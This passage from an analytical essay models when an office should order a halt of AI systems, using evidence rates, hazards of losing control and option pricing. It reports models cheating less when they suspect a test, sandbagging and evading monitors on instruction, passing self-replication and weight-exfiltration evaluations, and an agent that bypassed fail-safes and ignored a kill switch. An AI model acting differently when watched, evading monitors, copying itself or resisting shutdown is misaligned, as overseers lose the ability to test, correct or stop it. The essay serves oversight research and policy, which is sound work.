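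*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a more direct, though small, experiment. peralice added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of runs without the line and 53 percent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent. The result covers a single task and took a couple of days to produce, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a test that is obviously a test would have caught nearly all of the older model's cheating but only about a fifth of the newer model's.

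Counting how often models mention a test is a poor way to correct for this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six openly available models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 94 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of a test, and on any given prompt the signal scarcely predicted whether the model would mention one. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject and style between the test prompts and the conversations. Still, an auditor who sets aside the samples in which a model mentions the test should not assume that the rest are free of the problem.

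### Awareness can also make safe systems look dangerous

Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model's results look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and in 5 to 23 percent of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

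The results depended on what the model guessed the test was for. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect warnings did so in 61 percent of attempts. Models that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions did so in only 23 percent, presumably because a warning can look like an attempt to divert them. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Other experiments have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which artificially raising or lowering evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

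For the office, mistakes in opposite directions do not cancel out. Tests flag fewer dangerous models when those models behave better in tests than in use, and flag more safe models when those behave worse in tests than in use. Either change brings the likelihood ratio of a flag closer to 1 and lowers I.

Some of the improvement in newer models may well be real. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these cases and Sol's in 2.8 percent, so Astra's lower count could simply reflect that it was better at noticing tests. But among the tasks in which neither model showed any sign of awareness, Astra still received 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is the right comparison, though Heidari and colleagues'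 results make the absence of such signs less reassuring than it looks.

### Harder to monitor, harder to measure

Auditors have so far been able to partly address these problems by reading the model's reasoning. If a model fails a task, its actions may not show whether it made an honest mistake or failed on purpose, but its written reasoning sometimes does. Reading it can reduce both kinds of error by exposing a dangerous model that passes and clearing a safe one that makes mistakes.

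OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its reasoning contained. According to the system card, when OpenAI told models to obey a constraint in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra did so in 61 percent of medium-length cases, against 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 2 percent for GPT-5.5. When instructed to, Astra could also do badly on a test on purpose and evade monitors built to detect this.

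OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. It found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Astra's actions, viewed on their own, were somewhat easier to interpret than its predecessor's. The results do not show that Astra was hiding anything, but they do show that reading its reasoning would be less likely to reveal it if it were, and the likelihood ratio depends on that probability.

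Measurements of ability have run into a related difficulty. Ability affects the odds because a model that cannot carry out long tasks unaided is unlikely to escape control, whatever its inclinations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three different time horizons from the same runs, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting the expected answer from hidden code.

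| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose the office believed that a model becomes dangerous only when it can do a 40-hour week of work on its own. The office would find Sol safely below that threshold, above it or far above it, depending on how the test was scored. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond existing models, so the direct measurement contributed little to that conclusion.

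METR also found Sol's overt misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, and so would probably detect worse. If later models misbehaved much less openly, METR might become more worried, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Suppose dangerous models are so careful that 95 percent of them pass an audit, while only 80 percent of safe models pass because the rest make clumsy mistakes. A clean audit then has a likelihood ratio of 1.19 and slightly raises the probability of danger. OpenAI reviewed METR's report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but an office that relies on such reports still has to consider whether it would have seen an alarming one.

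If h rises as models improve, the evidence rate falls while the office waits, and there may be a limit to how much it can ever learn. Suppose the systems are dangerous, and I starts at 1.36 a year, the value of one strong test, and halves every year. The logarithm of the odds of danger then grows by about 2.0 in total, even if the office waits for ever, so the odds typically rise about sevenfold. An office that started at 1:1,000 would end up at around 1:140, short of the break-even odds of 1:100. It would probably say it was waiting for better evidence, but most of the evidence it would ever get would have come in the first two years.

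The decline is not inevitable. Infobae reports OpenAI as saying that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This suggests that testers can keep I up by rebuilding their tests, with increasing effort. Better methods for reading a model's internal signals could also raise I. An office should therefore estimate I separately for each year, and check old tests on new model organisms before relying on those tests.

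### Evidence that only use reveals

Some evidence comes only from ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen found large gaps between behaviour in a test and in practice, and the second formula for I counts incidents that can happen only if someone is running the systems. This raises the question of how widely to use a technology while its dangers are uncertain, on which economists disagree.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but may turn out to be dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives at a random moment. The damage is larger the more sectors use the technology by then, and some of them will be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, so a planner should begin with a few sectors and add others as confidence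 grows, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster, because more is at stake if a disaster comes.

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, generally favours faster adoption. In his analysis, regulators learn about harms from real-world use, so delaying adoption also delays discovering those harms and responding to them. The argument is stronger if society can reverse the adoption, because it can then withdraw from whatever turns out badly.

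In Acemoglu and Lensman's analysis, evidence arrives as time passes, however little society uses the technology, whereas in Gans's it arrives with use. A calculation that is in neither paper shows how much this difference matters. Suppose the odds that a technology is dangerous start at 1:4, and that a dangerous technology in full use causes a disaster at a rate of 0.5 a year. Society limits use to a tenth of the economy, and four years pass without a disaster. If evidence comes with time, the odds fall by a factor of e^2, to about 1:30, and expanding use is reasonable. If evidence comes in proportion to use, the odds fall by a factor of only e^0.2, to about 1:5, and society has learned very little.

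The office learns both from audits, which continue whether a model runs in ten data centres or a thousand, and from use, since some faults will show only among millions of users. But Gans's case for speed is strongest when adoption can be reversed, and after a loss of control it no longer can be. If wider use also raises the hazard, doubling use doubles both the yearly evidence from incidents and the yearly risk. The office then gets the same evidence from use for the same total risk of losing control, only sooner. A slower roll-out would do better, because audits would have more time to add evidence before that risk had built up.

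In either analysis, a year without disaster is reassuring only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by then. A system that behaves well until it can resist a halt causes none before that point, so the rate of visible incidents may be nearly the same for dangerous systems as for safe ones. In that case, a lack of incidents is little or no evidence of safety. Incidents that come to light only months later also make a year look quieter than it was. The learning that Gans describes also requires a society that can still respond after the harm appears. For the office, the most useful incidents are near misses such as the one AISI reported, in which a human reviewer stopped an attack and everyone could study it afterwards.

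All these calculations require the office to have some idea of how it will learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines what a regulator should do if it has none. In the paper's model, a developer learns privately about the harms and benefits of its technology and keeps deciding whether to continue, while the regulator can tax, subsidise or limit the work. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or when, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result.

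The solution is to leave development untaxed up to a fixed limit and then stop it. Without a tax, the developer is free to respond to what it discovers below the limit, including bad news. The limit guards against the developer slowly becoming more optimistic on weak evidence and never finding a reason to stop. With taxes or subsidies alone, the results in that case can be arbitrarily bad for the regulator. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit in response to its own evidence, which makes the limit in effect an adaptive speed limit.

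For the office, this could mean capping the number of data centres in which a model may run, and raising the cap when the office's own tests justify it. The office would have to judge each piece of evidence as it comes in, but would not need to forecast I. If clean results are as weak as those in the last row of the table on h, the office would have little reason to raise the cap.

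## Estimating how fast the ability to halt is being lost

Besides the evidence rate, the office needs to estimate the hazard, λ, which is the rate at which the power to halt AI is being lost. No statistics on this rate exist. Forecasters publish probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but using one of those directly would not give the office an estimate of λ.

### Danger, catastrophe and the loss of the power to halt

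"The risk" of AI can mean at least three probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that the systems are dangerous. The second, which forecasts of catastrophe estimate, is the probability that they do enormous harm by some date. The recovery window depends on the third, 1 − S(t), which is the probability that an order to halt would no longer work if the systems are dangerous.

The estimated probability of danger, p, and the ability to halt can change separately. Suppose a dangerous model copies itself to computers its owner doesn't know about, and the copies sit idle for two years. No catastrophe has happened, and p hasn't changed because nobody has noticed the copies, but the chance to regain control is gone. Now suppose auditors catch a model sabotaging its own safety tests while it still runs only in a single guarded building. Then p jumps towards 1, but a halt is as likely to work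 as it was the day before.

A forecast of catastrophe can still be a starting point. Say a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe within five years, if nobody orders a halt, at 10 percent, and the office puts the probability of danger at 25 percent. If only dangerous systems can cause the catastrophe, its probability given danger is 0.10/0.25, or 40 percent. If the ability to halt disappears at about the time the catastrophe arrives, 40 percent is also the chance of losing that ability. A probability q over T years corresponds to a constant hazard of

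λ = −ln(1 − q) / T,

which here is 0.51/5, or about 0.10 a year. An office that put the forecaster's 10 percent straight into the formula would get 0.02 a year and think it had nearly five times as long.

Dividing 40 percent by five years is a smaller mistake. It gives a hazard of 0.08 a year, which implies only a 33 percent chance over the five years. The error grows with the probability. A 90 percent chance over five years is a hazard of 0.46 a year, but division gives 0.18.

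Forecasts usually give the date of the harm, but the ability to halt may be lost well before then. If it is lost a year earlier, the 40 percent applies to the first four years and the hazard is 0.13 a year. Forecasters may also give a lower probability of harm because they assume governments will intervene in time. It would be circular for the office to rely on such a forecast when deciding whether to intervene, because the lower probability already assumes intervention.

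Hazard rates from economics require the same care. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the survival formula given earlier, but its hazard rate is the rate of human extinction, or an equally permanent loss, from any technology. That rate is not conditional on danger, and it doesn't measure when an order to halt would stop working.

### Copies outside the owner's control

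An order to switch off a model works only on computers that someone can find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks the skills a model would need to spread to other computers. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power (for example, by buying it from a cloud provider), getting a copy running and keeping it running. On 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

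These percentages measure success on simplified tasks, not the chance that a model escapes. Models did worst at the later stages, and a real escape would need every stage to succeed without anyone noticing. If a model passed each of four stages 60 percent of the time, independently, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. But with ten undetected attempts, it would have a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and found no evidence of any spontaneously trying to replicate.

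Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that the success rate for breaking into a computer and installing a working copy of a model rose from 6 to 81 percent over three releases from one developer. The target computers were deliberately weak.

To convert skills into a hazard rate, the office has to multiply the rate of attempts by the chance of success and by the chance that the copies survive a search. Suppose a dangerous system makes one serious attempt every two years, succeeds 13 percent of the time and leaves a copy that cannot be recalled in half of those successes. The hazard is then 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.03 a year. The tests provide only loose evidence about the chance of success, and the other two numbers are guesses.

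The chance that copies survive also depends on how far governments would go to remove them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three ways to fight an AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. If only a pulse or an internet shutdown could still stop a system, the office should count this at most partly as a working halt, because either measure would itself do great damage.

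### Released and stolen weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove the model's trained-in refusals, and the developer can't patch weaknesses because it no longer hosts the model. The institute cites external data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a gap that had narrowed over two years.

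This lag is the closest available measure of how long the recovery window lasts. If it still holds, and the office begins to suspect a new closed model today, other people could be running an open model of similar ability within four to eight months. An order to the closed model's developer would not stop those systems. But the lag measures ability, and danger may not spread the same way, because a hidden objective that arose in one company's training need not arise in another's.

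A halt may also remain partly possible after a model is published, because somebody still has to run it. Barnett and Scher point out that large numbers of advanced chips are easy to detect and their supply chain is concentrated, so governments could act on the chips instead. They warn that this may not last, since better algorithms may reduce the number of chips needed and more countries may learn to make their own. They don't settle how far capable models could spread before a halt became infeasible. One test they suggest for a model is whether the world could still halt AI after its release. Applying that test would come close to measuring S(t), which nobody has done.

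Theft has the same effect as publication, but the thief does not announce it. The office could therefore go on believing that a halt was possible months after the chance had passed.

### Economic dependence

If banks and hospitals cannot work without a model, officials may not dare to switch it off. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. These are plausible opinions from people who sell security software, but they do not show how much dependence would keep officials from ordering a shutdown.

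Business adoption surveys don't measure how fast firms are losing the ability to halt AI. They count the firms that use AI, so a firm that could return to its old methods in a week counts the same as one that has dismissed everyone who knew them. It would be more useful to ask firms how long they could operate without their main AI model and whether they have ever tried.

Most of the effect of dependence belongs in C, because dependence makes a halt more damaging even if the systems are safe. It adds to λ only to the extent that officials would no longer order a halt, or operators would no longer obey the order, despite strong evidence of danger. Raising both for the same reason would count the dependence twice. It would also confuse the decision, since a higher C is a reason to demand more evidence and a higher λ is a reason to wait less.

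### Missing powers and missing tools

An order also fails if nobody has the authority to give it or the means to enforce it. This mainly lowers S(0), the chance that an order works today, and adds little to the rate of loss, because the power is already missing.

In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would fill part of the gap. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee on 26 November. It would apply to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, the revenue threshold exempts a system in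 its first months on sale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

California's existing rules are weaker than its new proposal. A 2025 draft of SB 53, now the state's AI safety law, only required disclosure and did not oblige developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Under the November proposal, an order would stay in force while a company appealed, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. Independent bodies would also regularly test whether models could resist a shutdown or copy their components to other servers. The state concedes that it would struggle to disable models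 already running on independent servers.

Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model's release, and it would have to persuade a federal judge (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*). If the department were unwilling to act, no other agency could step in, though one clear authority may still be better than several disputed ones. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, consider it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

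Officials also need to know whom to order to halt. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing the US National Security Council's principals had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as a key need. Even if officials reach the right company, there may be no single machine to switch off, because powerful systems run across many computers, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains. Tom's Hardware mentions an OpenAI agent that bypassed several fail-safes and did not respond to a kill switch, so people had to stop it manually. One case is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it is a reason not to assume that S(0) is 1.

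### The Off Switch

The Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose would let officials shut down particular systems in an emergency and enforce a worldwide moratorium that might last decades. They could choose among levels of halt that differ in length and in the activities covered. A first version might operate only in the United States. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could abuse the switch and that hackers, or a misaligned AI, might use it to shut off other systems.

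Much of the design depends on control over chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technological readiness of 35 measures. It finds no technological hurdle for 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and limiting the release of open models. It rates eight as lacking even a working prototype, including chips that verify their own location and hardware mechanisms that restrict how chips are used. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, seems more optimistic about a related idea, chips that run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, it says that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

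The grades are preliminary estimates and cover only the technology, so a government might never track shipments even if doing so is technically easy. Barnett and colleagues also warn that tracking gets harder with delay, and cite a 2025 forecast that computing power for AI would grow tenfold in two years.

Besides lowering the hazard, a switch can reopen part of the recovery window, by making an order work where it would have failed. When an order may already fail today, the survival chance becomes

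S(t) = S(0) × exp(−total hazard from now until t).

Suppose S(0) is 0.70 and the hazard is 0.10 a year. Without a switch, S falls to 0.52 after three years. Suppose instead that the government finishes a switch after two years, when S is 0.57. The switch makes an order work in half of the cases where it would have failed, which raises S to 0.79, and it halves the hazard from then on. After three years S is 0.75, so an order then would be more likely to work than one given today. The office therefore has a reason to wait even if it learns nothing about the danger.

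The number of failures a switch can rescue depends on what caused them. A legislature can still pass a missing law late, but published model weights can't be retrieved. An office that counts on the switch should therefore find out which cause accounts for most of its hazard of losing the ability to halt.

### Adding the channels together

If any one channel is enough to end the ability to halt, and the channels work independently, the total hazard is the sum of their hazards. The table gives invented hazards, averaged over five years, for an office that estimates the total at 0.10 a year.

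| Channel | What people can measure now | What the office has to judge | Hazard a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies outside control | Success on simplified tests | How often a system would try, and whether copies survive a search | 0.03 |
| Released or stolen weights | Lag of open models | Whether those models are dangerous, and whether a halt would reach them | 0.04 |
| Economic dependence | Share of firms using AI | Whether officials would still give the order and firms obey | 0.02 |
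| Loss of legal or technical means | Laws in force, tools in use | Whether courts, politics or new designs will undo them | 0.01 |

The hazards in the last column are all estimates rather than measurements, so an office that reported the total of 0.10 as if it came from the institute's tests would hide most of how it reached that figure. The total is still useful for deciding what to fix. Removing the weights channel entirely would lower it to 0.06 and raise the chance of still being able to halt in five years from 61 to 74 percent, assuming a halt would certainly work today.

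The channels are probably not fully independent. For example, a model that steals its own weights could be counted in both of the first two rows, and adding the rows would then overstate the hazard. The sum could also understate the hazard if economic dependence made legislators reluctant to keep the legal power to halt AI.

### Four shapes of hazard

A 40 percent chance of losing the ability to halt within five years does not specify when in that period the loss is likely to happen. The formulas below assume that a halt today would certainly work.

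With a constant hazard,

S(t) = e^(−λt).

If thieves keep trying to steal an AI model and its owner's security improves about as fast as their methods, the risk of theft would be about the same next month as this month, however long the weights have been safe.

A hazard that rises with capability might start at λ₀ and grow at a rate g, so that

S(t) = exp(−λ₀ × (e^(gt) − 1) / g).

Self-replication is the most obvious way the ability to halt AI could be lost. As models improve, more of their attempts to copy themselves succeed, and as companies install them in more data centres, there are more places to hide. But the risk need not rise smoothly with test scores. A model that passed each of the first three stages of self-replication 90 percent of the time, but the fourth only 1 percent of the time, would complete all four less than 1 percent of the time. If the next version also passed the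 fourth stage 90 percent of the time, it would complete all four about 66 percent of the time.

The hazard may also be concentrated on a single date, such as the day a company has promised to publish a model's weights. If q is the chance that publication closes the window, S is 1 before that day and 1 − q after it. If the date is unknown, as with a rival's release, then

S(t) = 1 − q × F(t),

where F(t) is the probability that the date has arrived by time t. For example, the lag of open models might suggest a release at some point between four and eight months from now, with every moment in between equally likely. With q at 0.4, S stays at 1 for four months, is 0.8 after six and 0.6 from the eighth month on. The lag is a measurement, though an ageing one, and q is a judgement.

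Finally, the hazard may fall as governments build an Off Switch and companies secure their weights. If it starts at λ₀ and declines at a rate k,

S(t) = exp(−λ₀ × (1 − e^(−kt)) / k).

Under this formula, S never drops below exp(−λ₀/k), so some chance to halt always remains. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the corresponding point about catastrophe, that long-term survival is possible only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. They expect the hazard from technology to rise and then fall if policy is good, because a richer society will give up more consumption for safety.

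They also argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total hazard, since society spends less time in each risky state. This assumes protection keeps pace. They give a counterexample in which technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + t)^k while safeguards divide it by (1 + t)^2 on a fixed timetable. The total is finite if k is below 1, but speeding up technology so that k is above 1 makes it infinite, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. The office's situation looks more like the counterexample if chip controls and shutdown laws depend on legislatures, which do not speed up when models improve faster.

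All the hazards in the next table leave a 60 percent chance that a halt still works after five years.

| Shape | S after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.10 a year | 90% | 74% | 60% | 49% |
| Rising, doubles every year | 98% | 89% | 60% | 12% |
| Known date, four years away | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Unknown date, equally likely at any time in the first five years | 92% | 76% | 60% | 60% |
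| Falling, halves every year | 77% | 63% | 60% | 59% |

In the first year, an office with a falling hazard loses more than half of the ability to halt that it will ever lose, while one with a rising hazard loses almost none. The best time to act therefore differs between the two, as a later section shows.

An office that consults forecasters should therefore ask for estimates over more than one period. Suppose they put the chance of losing the ability to halt, if AI is dangerous, at 40 percent over five years. Their estimate for the first year helps show how the hazard changes over time. About 10 percent suggests a constant hazard, 2 percent a rising one and 23 percent a falling one. If the loss depends on an event whose date is unknown, the first-year estimate would be 8 percent, which is too close to 10 for anyone to tell the two cases apart by judgement. The office would also have to ask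 about the seventh year, or ask the forecasters what event they have in mind.

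## Solving the case of a constant hazard

If the hazard and the evidence rate both stay constant, the halting threshold has a short formula:

halting threshold = (C/B) × (1 + I/λ).

The office should halt when the odds of danger reach the break-even odds, C/B, multiplied by the term in brackets. An office that learns five times as fast as it loses control should therefore wait until the odds reach six times break-even. Like Wald's lines, the threshold is constant over time, because an office that still has control in its tenth year faces the same hazard and learns at the same rate as in its first.

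The formula comes from the theory of financial options. To use that theory, the office has to describe its evidence as a noisy signal and work out what it learns from still being in control.

### Evidence as a noisy signal

Suppose the evidence reaches the office as a steady stream of small findings, none of which settles the matter. Statisticians model such a stream with Brownian motion, W(t), a random path whose change over t years has an average of zero and a variance of t. In the version that *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (2026) analyses, an observer sees

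X(t) = θt + W(t)

and has to work out whether the drift, θ, is 1 or −1. For the office, the drift depends on whether the systems are dangerous. The logarithm of the odds then rises by an average of I a year if they are dangerous and falls by an average of I if they are safe, with a variance of 2I a year in both cases. If I is 0.5, the standard deviation over one year is 1, twice the average change. In about 31 percent of years, the evidence about a dangerous system will therefore point the wrong way.

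Real evidence comes in pieces, but according to *Sequential Probability Ratio Test for the detection of a single electron spin*, a running log-likelihood ratio can be treated as Brownian motion if its mean and variance grow in proportion to the number of observations. Independent tests of one kind meet this condition, but the office's formula also requires the variance to be about twice the mean. The audits that flag 60 percent of dangerous systems and 20 percent of safe ones come close, with a mean of 0.38 and a variance of 0.77 when the systems are dangerous. The test that flags 80 and 10 percent has a mean of 1.36, so its variance should be about 2.73, but it is 2.05. The formula therefore suits an office with many weak audits better than one with a single strong test a year.

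### Continued control as evidence

Only dangerous systems can escape a halt in this model, so each year in which the office keeps control is some evidence of safety. The chance that control lasts until time t is S(t) if the systems are dangerous and 1 if they are safe. The likelihood ratio of continued control is therefore S(t) itself, and

odds at time t = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the signal × S(t).

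*Stopping problems with an unknown state* (Ekström and Wang, 2022) derives this adjustment for a general class of problems in which an opportunity may vanish at a rate that depends on the unknown state. If the office starts at odds of 1:99 and λ is 0.1 a year, keeping control for five years with no other news multiplies the odds by 0.61, to about 1:163. If λ is 1 a year, keeping control for one year multiplies them by 0.37.

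Continued control, like a year without disaster, is reassuring only if dangerous systems would probably have broken free by now and the office can tell that it still has control. If a thief may have copied the weights unnoticed, the office cannot tell, so the probability of danger does not change.

The best time to halt is the same whether or not the office can see that it still has control. An office that cannot see this should multiply the odds by S(t), the probability that an order will still work against dangerous systems, which gives the earlier break-even rule, odds × S × B > C. Campbell and colleagues prove more generally that the best rule does not depend on whether the observer can see the deadline pass. No decision matters once the opportunity has gone, so the observer can act as if it is still there.

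The office should therefore multiply by S(t) only once, whichever reason applies. Multiplying twice, once because control has lasted and again because an order may fail, would make it halt too late. However, the office should tell the public different things in the two cases. If control has visibly lasted five years, the probability of danger has fallen from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. If control might have been lost unnoticed during those five years, the probability of danger is still 1 percent, and if the systems are dangerous, there is a 39 percent chance that a halt would come too late.

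### The halt as a put option

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike. The holder of an American put can use this right at any time, and a perpetual one never expires. If the strike is $100 and the share costs $90, using the option now gains $10. The share might later fall to $70, raising the gain to $30, but money that arrives later is worth less because of interest. The holder should therefore sell once the price has fallen far enough below the strike.

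For the office, the odds of safety take the place of the share price. A halt becomes more valuable as these odds fall, but a later halt is less likely to work. To see that the match is exact, let τ be the time at which some plan orders a halt, and Z the odds of safety at that time, with continued control taken into account. Compared with never halting, the plan is worth

p × B × E[e^(−λτ)] − (1 − p) × C × (chance of a false halt).

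The average E covers dangerous systems only, and e^(−λτ) is the chance that control lasts until the halt order. If the plan never calls for a halt, this term is zero.

The second part of the formula concerns safe systems, but the office can rewrite it as an average over dangerous ones. Odds of safety of Z mean that the record so far is Z times as likely to have come from safe systems as from dangerous ones still under control. Replacing each false halt accordingly gives

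value = p × C × E[e^(−λτ) × (B/C − Z)].

Apart from the constant p × C, this is the value of a put option with strike B/C on a share priced at Z, when the interest rate is λ.

| Perpetual American put | The office's decision |
|---|---|
| Share price | Odds of safety |
| Strike | B/C |
| Interest rate, r | Hazard, λ |
| Variance of the share's returns, σ² | Twice the evidence rate, 2I |
| Using the option | Ordering a halt |

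For the standard option formula to apply, the odds of safety must also move like a share price. In the standard pricing model, the price of a share that pays no dividend grows on average at the interest rate. When the systems are dangerous, the signal alone leaves the average odds of safety unchanged, because occasional misleading evidence raises them a lot while accurate evidence lowers them a little at a time. Continued control raises the odds at the rate λ. The hazard therefore replaces the interest rate in both discounting and growth, and the office can use the formula unchanged.

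Henry McKean worked out the value of the perpetual put in 1965, by turning the question of when to stop into a differential equation with an unknown boundary, as *Alternative Characterizations of American Put Options* (2019) recounts. Privault (2024), in *American Options*, derives the result step by step. The holder should sell as soon as the share price falls to

L* = 2rK / (2r + σ²),

where K is the strike. With λ for r, 2I for σ² and B/C for K, the office should halt when the odds of safety fall to (B/C) × λ/(λ + I). Turning this upside down gives the odds of danger:

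(C/B) × (λ + I)/λ = (C/B) × (1 + I/λ).

### Checking the threshold

The same answer comes from trying every possible threshold and picking the best. Let k be a threshold divided by the starting odds, so that k is 6 if the odds have to rise sixfold. Privault calculates the average discount on a put that its holder uses at a chosen price. In the office's terms, this average is the chance of a halt in time if the systems are dangerous:

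chance of a halt in time = k^(−λ/I).

When the office halts, the odds have risen by a factor of k, so everything it has seen, including continued control, is k times as probable for a dangerous system as for a safe one. Halts of safe systems must then be k times rarer than timely halts of dangerous ones:

chance of a false halt = k^(−1−λ/I).

In units of B, a plan with a threshold at odds m is therefore worth

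p × k^(−λ/I) × (1 − (C/B)/m).

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero again gives m = (C/B) × (1 + I/λ). The starting odds do not appear in this formula, so two offices that start with different odds but agree on everything else should halt at the same odds. With C/B at 0.01, a starting probability of 1 percent, I at 0.5 and λ at 0.1 a year, the threshold is odds of 0.06, or a probability of 5.7 percent, and the plan is worth 0.0058. With a threshold of 3 percent it is worth 0.0054, and with 10 percent, 0.0056.

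Ekström and Wang reach the formula by another route. Their "hiring problem", which Campbell and colleagues later generalised, is about a company that may lose a candidate to another job. Hiring a good candidate gains d and hiring a bad one costs c. Good candidates disappear at a constant rate λ₁ and bad ones at λ₀, and the company discounts the future at a rate r. It should hire when the odds that the candidate is good reach

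b = (c/d) × γ/(γ − 1),

where γ is the solution above 1 of

I × γ(γ − 1) + (λ₀ − λ₁) × γ − (r + λ₀) = 0.

In the office's problem, safe systems never escape control and there is no discounting, so λ₀ and r are zero. The equation then gives γ = 1 + λ/I, and b becomes (C/B) × (1 + I/λ).

Ekström and Wang treat their problem as a call option, the right to buy, on the odds that the candidate is good. The derivation above uses a put on the odds of safety. Alfonsi and Jourdain (2018), in *A Call-Put Duality for Perpetual American Options*, explain why both work. With constant volatility, a put has the same value as a call with the share price and strike swapped, and the interest rate and dividend rate swapped. In the call, the hazard acts as a dividend, which the holder misses by waiting.

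The extra terms in the hiring problem can also be used to test two of the office's simplifications. Suppose control over safe systems disappears as fast as control over dangerous ones, for example because developers publish the weights of both. Continued control is then no evidence of safety, and waiting may also prevent a false halt because the office may lose the ability to halt at all. In the example with λ at 0.1, this raises the threshold only slightly, from 5.7 to 6.4 percent. Discounting both losses by 3 percent a year lowers it to 4.8 percent.

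### Three hazards compared

In the next table, C/B is 0.01, the probability of danger starts at 1 percent, and the evidence rate is 0.5 a year. A halt order is certain to work on the first day.

| Hazard a year | Probability of danger at which to halt | Dangerous systems halted in time | Safe systems halted | Average wait before a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 92% | 2% | 7.7 years |
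| 0.1 | 5.7% | 70% | 12% | 3.0 years |
| 1 | 1.5% | 45% | 31% | 3 months |

The last column covers only cases in which the office orders a halt while it still has control. Its values are ln k divided by I + λ.

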